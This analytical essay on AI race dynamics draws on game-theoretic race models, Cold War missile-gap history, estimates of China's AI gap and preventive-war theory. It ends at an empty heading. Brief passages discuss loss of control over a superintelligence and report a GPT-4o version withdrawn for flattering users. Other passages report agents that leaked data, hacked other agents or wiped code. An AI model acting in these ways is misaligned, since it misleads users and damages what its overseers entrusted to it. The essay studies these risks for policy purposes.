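Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish between building more of a known weapon and trying to be first with a new one. The countries in Richardson's model do the former, and none of them wins because each extra missile is much like the last. A technology race may have a winner, who might gain a great deal at once. The usual dangers of an arms race are war and wasted money, but a dangerous technology can also cause a disaster while its makers are still developing it. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet biological weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

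In AI, a lead may also compound, and the race may have no clear finish line. Suppose the leader's AI scores 120 on some scale, the rival's scores 100, and both improve by 10 per cent a month. After a year the leader is still 20 per cent ahead. But if the better AI speeds up its maker's research, so that the leader improves by 12 per cent a month, the lead grows to 49 per cent. By contrast, having twice as many missiles does not in itself help a country build the next one faster.

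### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with a finish line, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone equally.

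Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an e of 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at an e of 1 it would mind losing to a rival as much as a disaster. Each team then picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others are doing. When skill can be anything from 0 to 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

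| | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The danger also depends on what the teams know. Two teams that know nothing about their skill take every precaution, because cutting corners is unlikely to decide the race. A team that knows only its own skill takes risks if it is weak. When everyone's skill is public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead of a challenger that is tempted to cut its own. When enmity (e) is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, while one that is 1 ahead takes every precaution.

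There are exceptions. If skill ranges only from 0 to 0.5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster with two teams is 67 per cent when skill is public and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the weak teams that take risks are less likely to win against more rivals.

The fastest team always wins in that version. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, with a number m that sets how much a small lead matters. If one side is 0.1 ahead, it has a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 65 per cent chance when m is 6. As m becomes very large, the faster side's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent. High values of m make the race more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to win it.

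Luck also changes the effect of information. When two states can see each other's progress, both can relax if they are far apart, but both cut corners if they are close. When m is low, the relaxing effect is stronger, and public information is safer than private. When m and enmity are both high, public information is more dangerous. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, this change happens at an m of about 6.

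Their main historical illustration is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The United States imposed secrecy and, in 1944, spent 0.4 per cent of its national output on the project. It also held the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The case is good evidence that governments spend more when success looks certain, but weaker evidence that they become careless, because physicists had calculated that igniting the atmosphere was very improbable.

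Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is a refinement of an existing one. That describes much of AI, since developers have found that more computing power and data usually produce a better model. The leading American companies are also similar in capability, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. By this reasoning, today's AI race is near the dangerous case, where everyone can see that the gap is small.

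The assumption that safety work always slows a developer down is more doubtful. Customers do not want a model that deletes their files, and some of the techniques that made models more obedient also made them more useful. A company in a hurry would have no reason to skip that work. The assumption fits better where precautions delay a release and customers never notice the benefit, as with tests for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

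In both models only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in reality every AI company releases its own products. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter too. A side that is careful then bears the whole slowdown itself, but the benefit depends partly on a rival that may not be careful.

### When the winner loses control

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme like the Manhattan Project. For the sake of argument, they accept the beliefs of racing's advocates that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any other military and that governments understand this. They then ask what else would have to be true.

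An AI able to defeat every other country's military could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman define loss of control as losing the ability to constrain a system when it acts in ways that nobody intended. They do not say how likely this is, but they argue that the assumption behind the race, that AI could give one country a decisive military lead, makes it both worse and more probable. Such a lead would require very rapid progress, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling the new system. Competition would also draw money and researchers away from that work.

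Advocates of racing often reply that a comfortable lead would give the leader time to be careful. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival that saw itself losing by a wide margin might attack, and would wait only if it thought it could still win. In that case the race is close and the leader has no time to be careful.

Even a superintelligence that obeyed orders could threaten democracy, because the few people who commanded it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. This is a serious objection to the claim that America must win to protect democracy. The threat to democracy would matter less to the Chinese Communist Party, but a party that guards its own power so closely has reason to fear an AI project it might not be able to control.

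Loss of control differs from the losses that relative-gains theorists worry about, because it would fall on both countries whoever caused it. Katzke and Futerman put the choice into numbers, shown here from one state's side:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 10 | 0 |
| State builds | 2 | 1 |

By the same calculation as in the Stag Hunt, restraint is better whenever the rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to restrain itself. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could make restraint worthwhile.

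The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning the race alone. If leaders valued winning at 9, they would need to be 50 per cent sure that their rival would show restraint. If they valued it at 12, more than mutual restraint, they would build regardless of what the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. So the argument can persuade leaders who already take loss of control seriously, but an official who puts that risk at 1 per cent has little reason to accept the value of 2.

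Even a leader who did take it seriously might race. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it regards that as just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would then build. It would hold back only if it thought China was less than 10 per cent likely to build.

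The assumption that winning would bring dominance may also be false. Mateusz, writing for the think tank Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to run together:

- AI could in principle give one superpower a decisive advantage.
- American dominance would be a good thing.
- The United States could get such AI soon enough to justify the cost.
- Racing is still America's best option after its rivals have reacted.

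Someone can accept the first two and reject the others. If the third is false, a race could give both countries more dangerous weapons without giving either a decisive lead, much as the superpowers ended up in a nuclear stand-off.

### Whether a faster race might be safer

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, disagree about speed. Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments cannot tell what their rivals have or where their limits are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer the uncertainty lasts, the more chances there are to misjudge, so a faster race might be safer if both sides could follow it.

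She also expects AGI to help once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate how the other side would see a blockade or sanctions, and rivals that ran similar simulations might misjudge each other less often. For this to work, each side would have to disclose roughly how much computing power it was using and how its models performed on tests, though not its code. Kreps admits that a state that disclosed this information while its rival did not could put itself at a disadvantage.

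Brundage thinks that competition is already making companies careless. A few years ago some of them held back a finished model for months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks. The published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that the company might relax its safeguards if competitors did. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the speed-up, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more of the known problems before release.

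They also expected very different timetables. Kreps allowed 15 to 30 years for full AGI, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. If the murky period will be short anyway, Kreps's case for hurrying is much weaker and her case for openness is more urgent.

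Speed does not bring openness by itself, and competition gives companies and governments reasons for secrecy. Openness also has a drawback if Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that close rivals cut corners when they can see each other clearly. Kreps worries about wars that start from a misjudgement and Brundage mainly about accidents and misuse, so both could be right. Better information might make war less likely and accidents more likely.

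Evidence from 2026 supports Brundage about the companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, lists AI agents that leaked sensitive information, hacked other agents inside the same firm or wiped a company's code. In a survey of companies that already use AI, almost a quarter said they used agents at least moderately, but only a fifth of the companies had a mature system for governing them. None of the incidents resembled the disaster in the race models, and Jackson points out that small failures can be a good sign because firms learn from them.

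The leading laboratories have a harder decision. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a visible margin can be careful and still stay ahead. But a six-month margin, the low end of Anthropic's estimate for Mythos, leaves time to fix a known flaw in a model and probably not to solve a basic problem of control, and every month of delay shortens it.

### Who is racing, and for what

Richardson's equations describe two governments. Armstrong and colleagues model a race between teams, which is closer to how AI companies compete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be racing one another for customers, researchers and investors even if China had no AI industry. Brundage adds that some of these companies define themselves as safer or more open than the others, which makes them suspicious of one another's motives.

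The involvement of companies as well as states makes signals harder to interpret. Kreps warns that companies follow their own timetables, so a government may mistake a rival company's product launch for a move by the rival state. During the Cold War, by contrast, a new Soviet missile meant that someone in the Soviet government had wanted it.

Merging the companies into one national project would reduce the number of teams, as Armstrong and colleagues generally recommend. But if each country did this, two state projects would be competing in an openly military contest, and enmity would probably rise. In the table above, when everyone's skill is public, going from five teams to two at full enmity cuts the risk from 67 to 42 per cent, but raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 with two teams increases it from 23 to 42 per cent. Merging five fairly friendly companies into two hostile state projects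 could therefore lose part of the benefit of having fewer teams.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation have described at least five races between the United States and China. In Jackson's list, the countries compete to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to supply the rest of the world with AI and to use it in their armed forces and intelligence services. The fifth is a race towards lower safety standards, which both should try to avoid. A country can be ahead in one race and behind in another, and the race to supply other countries has little in common with a race for a secret weapon.

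Some writers therefore object to the term "arms race". Heather Roff argued in 2019 that AI is a general technology rather than a weapon, and that calling the competition an arms race makes cooperation harder. Paul Scharre noted in a 2021 article that the term usually means exceptionally fast growth in military spending, whereas AI took up only a tiny share of defence budgets. He still worried that armed forces would rush systems into service before testing them properly. That risk describes the military side better than "arms race" does, although commercial spending now looks like one of Richardson's runaway cases.

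Several of the five races also have no obvious end. Jackson uses Jeffrey Ding's comparison between a sprint to invent advanced AI and a marathon to spread it through the economy, and adds that accidents will slow some competitors more than others. In a hypothetical case, country A gets advanced AI first and gains 100 units a year from it, but loses 40 to accidents and misuse. Country B starts two years later and gains the same 100, but loses only 20 because it was more careful. B's total gains catch up with A's in the eighth year and stay ahead from then on, provided A cannot use its two-year lead to stop B from competing.

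## Fear of losing and the misjudged rival

A country that comes second in a technology race may lose little, because it can copy the winner and learn from its accidents, but governments rarely plan on that basis. In 1942 American physicists feared that Germany would build the atomic bomb first, and in 1960 American senators feared that the Soviet Union would soon have several times as many missiles as the United States. Both fears were mistaken, and both helped to produce new weapons. American officials also underestimated the Soviet Union at times, so a government that feels safely ahead can also be mistaken.

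### Why planners prepare for the worst case

Suppose analysts think there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival will build 10 missiles and a 20 per cent chance that it will build 100. The government wants to match whatever the rival builds. Each missile it is short counts as a loss of 9, because a gap might invite an attack, and each extra missile counts as a loss of 1.

If the government builds 10 missiles, its expected loss is 20 per cent of 90 × 9, or 162. If it builds 100, its expected loss is 80 per cent of 90 × 1, or 72. So it builds 100, even though the rival will probably build 10. With these losses per missile, it would do the same whenever it thought the rival was more than 10 per cent likely to build 100.

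The calculation is sensible, but the rival can make it too, and will now see 100 missiles aimed at it. The calculation also depends on a guess, which supporters of the larger force only have to keep above 10 per cent. Anyone who doubts the threat has to show that something in a closed country does not exist.

### The bomber gap

At an air show near Moscow in 1955, the Soviet air force seems to have flown the same few long-range bombers past foreign observers more than once. American intelligence officials soon predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred such bombers by 1960, but it had fewer than 200 that year. Congress added more than $900 million to the Air Force's budget in 1956. American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet bases that July. The photographs showed few of the new bombers, but the US government kept the flights secret.

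### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, a few weeks before Sputnik. That December, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have up to ten prototypes ready for use by mid-1959. By August 1958 the agencies thought they could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1962, according to the encyclopedia entry *Missile gap*.

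Khrushchev tried to encourage American fears of a missile gap. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had begun mass-producing ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact, according to the CIA history *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). Defence Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

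There were already signs that he was wrong. A panel of missile experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 tests between November 1958 and July 1959, and by August they had counted only 15. The panel decided that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the agencies abandoned the idea of a crash effort. Their new forecasts, which they approved in February 1960, were still far too high:

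| | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The analysts' main mistake was to assume that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, widely because they kept testing it. But the SS-6 was huge and used a fuel that could not be stored in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better design, which the Americans did not know.

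By the spring of 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, which would have been very hard to hide. Air Force officers concluded instead that the search was missing the sites. Nobody could yet prove them wrong, because U-2s had covered only part of the Soviet Union.

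The forecasts also tended to suit the interests of those who made them. In August 1960 the Army and Navy expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA's director expected 400, and the Air Force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, expected 700. Parkinson and Potter say that the 36 dissenting footnotes to that estimate served each service's short-term interests. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, judged the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately.

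General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, said publicly that the Soviets could destroy the forces the United States would need for retaliation. Senators Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy often supported the generals against President Dwight Eisenhower. In January 1960 Eisenhower's new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, because intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Johnson, chairing the Senate hearing, demanded to know why the agencies had changed their method. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap that year.

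Satellite photographs and a spy's reports settled the question of the missile gap. In August 1960 an American satellite returned its first usable film of the Soviet Union. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them the gap was a hoax. That September the US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers, while the Air Force still thought there had been about 50 in mid-1961, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. By later counts there had been four, while the United States had about 40 ICBMs.

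The agencies still estimated, correctly, that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

### What the United States built

After Sputnik, Eisenhower offered medium-range missiles to NATO allies, and by the early 1960s Britain, Italy and Turkey had American-made missiles on their soil. In 1962, Kennedy secretly promised to remove the ones in Turkey.

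Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he had found no missile gap. The next month Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress to speed up construction of Polaris missile submarines and double production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 656 missiles on 41 Polaris submarines.

The gap does not explain all of these. Eisenhower had started both programmes, and submarines gave the United States a secure second strike. But McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

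Correcting the mistake also had risks. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, publicly announced that America was far ahead. Khrushchev could no longer count on the influence his boasts had given him. Many historians think this was one reason he sent missiles to Cuba the next year, since his many medium-range missiles could reach the United States from there.

### The Manhattan Project without a German bomb

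The American atomic bomb also began with a false alarm about a German bomb, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl explain in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years and because Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans did not know this, and Belfield and Ruhl think the physicists were right to press ahead at the time.

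In November 1944 Alsos, an American scientific intelligence team following the Allied armies, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, remarked to an army officer that the United States would not have to use its own. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos that winter because his reason for joining no longer existed. Hardly anyone followed him. He later recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some worried about their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test.

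Fear of a rival had started the project, but by then there were other reasons to continue it. The same is probably true of American AI companies, which are also racing one another.

### When the rival was further along

In 1945 scientists advising the government thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three to four years, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might take twenty. Intelligence officials later settled on a date in between, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, several years earlier than they had predicted. They had overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to find enough uranium, and they did not know how much its spies had learned. In January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered work to go ahead on the hydrogen bomb.

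After the missile gap turned out to be false, American forecasts erred in the other direction, repeatedly underestimating the Soviet missile force in the mid-1960s. In 1965 McNamara said the Soviets had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to win it. But they were building ICBMs quickly, and by about 1970 they had more than the United States.

The West's most serious underestimate concerned the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, and soon afterwards secretly expanded its programme behind a network of civilian-looking institutes called Biopreparat. When anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviets blamed tainted meat, and some respected American scientists found the story plausible. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. Western governments suspected it existed but had little idea of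 its size until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

The type of technology helps explain these mistakes. An ICBM force needs railways, fuel depots and launch pads, so the Americans could count the launchers once satellites could photograph these sites. A germ-weapons plant, however, looks much like a vaccine factory. AI has something in common with both, because a large data centre is visible from space, but a photograph doesn't show what its owners are training.

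### How far behind Chinese models are

Americans can measure one part of the Chinese effort directly, because Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to test. Several groups published estimates of the gap in 2026:

- CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.
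- The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that leading Chinese open-weight models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.
- Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. On hacking skills the gap was six to seven months, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports.
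- By December the overall gap between the countries was about six and a half months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that it could reach nine.

So China is somewhere between four and nine months behind, and it is not clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Yet newspapers have reported that it has almost disappeared. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent in April, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who put it at 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that this was the lowest on record.

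These figures can all be correct. The 3 per cent is the difference between 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's on the LiveBench test. If American models took eight months to climb from 81 to 83 on such a test, a rival that scored 81 today would be eight months behind.

In CAISI's results, the gap between V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the choice of test. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On two tests whose questions are not public, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent in abstract reasoning and 44 per cent in rewriting software in a different programming language, while GPT-5.5 scored 79 and 78. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only two months.

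Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that a Norwegian researcher, Havard Tveit Ihle, found the same pattern across many models. Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Ihle thinks Chinese developers may be tailoring their models to the public tests, perhaps without meaning to. That possibility is the best reason to trust the longer estimates more.

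For a government worried about security, a model's hacking ability matters more than its mathematical ability. In July the American and British institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. The best American models scored 76.2 per cent on average and took full control in 20 cases. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and never took full control, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated break-in to a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the American models.

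The institutes turned off the American models' safeguards for these tests, whereas K3 helped with the attacks without refusing. Ordinary criminals get the American models with their safeguards on, so for them the practical difference between K3 and those models may be much smaller than the scores suggest.

### Winning and losing in American politics

American politicians often describe the race as closer than test results indicate. In June 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, said a Chinese model was now "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). That comparison excluded Anthropic's strongest models, which the company had switched off because of the administration's own restrictions. On another occasion Sacks said the United States was six to nine months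 ahead, which fits the measurements, and added that "every month counts". In both cases he used the gap to argue against slowing American companies.

The argument became more prominent in September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States "will lose the race to China" if it rushes regulation, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they be American than Chinese. Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China.

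People who want to slow AI development also cite the race in their arguments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have time to be careful. China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. A Carnegie Endowment scholar told CBS News that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert dominance.

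Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer from anyone. In theory, some number of missiles would have satisfied believers in the missile gap, but a government that wants the largest possible lead will never feel far enough ahead to relax.

Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, argues that Americans discount the tests because they worry about other Chinese advantages, and often mistake ambitions for achievements. China's researchers are talented, for example, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. CIA analysts made a similar mistake in 1959, when they believed Khrushchev's claim that the Soviet Union was mass-producing missiles.

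Some of those who raise the alarm about China also gain from it. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of 62 academic publications, found critics who think technology companies and defence contractors promote the threat to avoid regulation and win contracts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which has argued that copyright rules for AI would harm America's chances against China. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi complains that others respond to each strong Chinese model by proposing to sell China more chips. A speaker's interest is a reason to check a claim against tests the speaker did not choose, but it does not make the claim false. The Air Force's warnings about Soviet ICBMs, for example, would have been roughly right a decade later.

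### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

In 2025 the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as saying that a race needs "at least two competitors trying to win" and that the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them based in the United States.

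Much of the evidence supports him. Beijing's "AI Plus" plan sets targets for using AI but none for reaching AGI. According to DW, Chinese companies have concentrated on cheap, open models built on "good enough" technology. In the United States, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 plan.

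But some Chinese companies have ambitious aims. DeepSeek's founder has said for years that AGI is the goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said his company was working towards superintelligence. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that China would match the best American models of the day by early 2027, a founder of Z.AI replied that it would not take that long.

China's shortage of chips makes its government's intentions harder to judge. A government that wanted to race but lacked the chips would also promote cheap models and wide adoption, much as Germany in 1942 spent its scarce resources on weapons it could finish. If Chinese companies get many more chips, how the government uses them will be better evidence of its intentions than its current plans. At present there is a strong case that Beijing wants to stay close behind the Americans, but only a weak one that it is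 making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's larger worry is that the story could come true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel that it has to if enough Americans insist that a race is under way. A Chinese planner who applied the missile calculation would have reason to race if they thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that the American speeches were serious.

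### Guarding against both mistakes

Belfield and Ruhl recommend that governments collect as much intelligence as possible about what rivals can do and intend, and judge it soberly, without being swayed by alarmists. In the missile example, the government that builds 100 missiles expects to waste 72. It would waste none if it knew what the rival was doing, so it should be willing to spend up to the price of 72 missiles to find out.

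Good intelligence may be harder to get on AI. Belfield and Ruhl cite the automation expert Missy Cummings, who warns that AI advances are fairly easy to fake and that a convincing fake could push other countries into chasing abilities nobody has. Public scores make faking easier, so governments need private tests like CAISI's. But those tests cover only models that companies release, and a secret programme would not release any.

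The counterargument is that countries have lost leads through complacency before. He and Heeks quote a 2018 warning by Michael Horowitz that the United States could take its superiority for granted and fall behind, as Britain's Royal Navy did with aircraft carriers. Britain had the first carriers with full-length flight decks, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were ahead. The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak also shows that a rival can break a promise for years without outsiders proving it.

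How readily a government should build for the worst case depends on how much harm overreacting does. In the missile example, an unnecessary missile is a loss of only 1, so a 10 per cent chance of the worst case is enough to justify building the larger force. Overreacting does far more harm if rushing AI development raises the chance of a disaster. Suppose each unnecessary step is a loss of 9, the same as falling short by one. Building for the worst case would then have an expected loss of 648, against 162 for building for the likely case, and would make sense only if the worst case were more than 50 per cent likely. An official who thinks hurried AI could be catastrophic should therefore want much better evidence of a Chinese surge before telling American companies to speed up than Eisenhower's critics needed before asking for more missiles.

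## Preventive war in theory and in the record

A government that expects a rival to overtake it can build more weapons, as the United States did after Sputnik, or attack while it still has the advantage. Such an attack is preventive because it aims to stop the rival from growing stronger. A pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is about to begin.

Governments often blur the difference between pre-emptive and preventive war. Many international lawyers accept some right to strike an enemy that is about to attack, but very few accept a right to strike one that may become dangerous in five years. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration set out a doctrine of "pre-emption", and the next year it invaded Iraq, which was not about to attack the United States.

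### Why both sides can prefer peace and still fight

War destroys things that two rivals could have shared, so there is nearly always a settlement that both should prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that they hide their real strength and bluff about how far they will go. Another is the commitment problem, in which neither side can trust the other to keep its word.

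Fearon illustrates the pre-emptive version with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Each would be tempted to cheat even if sure that the other would not, unlike the hunters in the Stag Hunt.

Suppose two states share something worth 100, each loses 10 by fighting, and whichever strikes first has a 65 per cent chance of winning everything. Striking first is then worth 55 to either of them. No division of 100 gives both sides 55, so at least one of them will always want to attack. If each lost 20 by fighting, striking first would be worth only 45, and neither would want to attack under an even split.

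Fearon doubts that leaders have reasoned in quite this way, even in July 1914. Leaders then believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, but they had the same weapons in the preceding years and had stayed at peace. He thinks preventive motives have mattered more.

### A worked example of preventive war

Preventive war requires only a change in power over time, not an advantage in striking first. Suppose two states want a prize worth 1 a year, and each year's benefits count for 0.9 of the previous year's. Holding the whole prize forever is then worth 10. If State B fights this year, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning the prize for good. State A is growing fast, so from next year B's chance will be only 20 per cent. Fighting reduces B's payoff by c.

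If B fights now, it can expect half of 10 minus the cost, or 5 − c. If B waits, the most that A can offer is the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year, A will concede only enough to keep B from fighting. War would then be worth 2 − c to B, so A will concede exactly that much, or nothing if 2 − c is below zero. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × max(0, 2 − c)

| Cost of war to B (c) | War now | Best possible peace | B's choice |
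|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9 | War |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | War |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

Both states could do better without a war. When c is 1, A could give B 0.45 of the prize every year, which is worth 4.5 to B and leaves A with 5.5. But once A is strong, it will have no reason to keep giving B that share, and B already knows this.

Under Fearon's own formula, B would fight at any cost below 22, not 4, because the formula allows A to demand more than the whole prize once A is strong. No state can give up more than the whole prize, so 4 is the more sensible limit. The correction matters most when war would be extremely destructive, because the original formula then greatly overstates B's incentive to fight.

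In this example B fears the peace it would have to accept, not a later attack by A. Fearon points to the Gulf War of 1991, when American officials worried about the bargaining power of a state that controlled so much oil, though nobody thought Iraq would go on from Kuwait to invade the United States. The two governments in the example also understand each other perfectly, so the reassurance that can calm a spiral of fear would not help.

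Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind both preventive and pre-emptive wars. Such shifts also explain fights over places such as the Golan Heights, which make their holder stronger in the next dispute. When power shifts more slowly, concessions can prevent war. If B's chance of winning fell from 50 to 20 per cent over ten years, at 3 points a year, A could concede enough to keep the peace. With the cost of war (c) at 1, fighting now would be worth 4 to B. Waiting would be worth up to 4.33, which is 1 from A's concessions this year plus 0.9 × 3.7, the discounted value of fighting next year.

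A could also limit its own growth. In the fast version, B would not attack if A left it with at least a 44 per cent chance next year. Fearon thinks European powers were doing something similar when a state that gained territory let its neighbours take some too.

Most very fast shifts in power come from a decision to build something, usually nuclear weapons. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses the work of Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who conclude from this that if a rival can see such a project, its threat to attack should stop the project from starting. War becomes likely when states can hide their projects, and the attacker may then hit a country that is not building anything.

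### Germany in 1914

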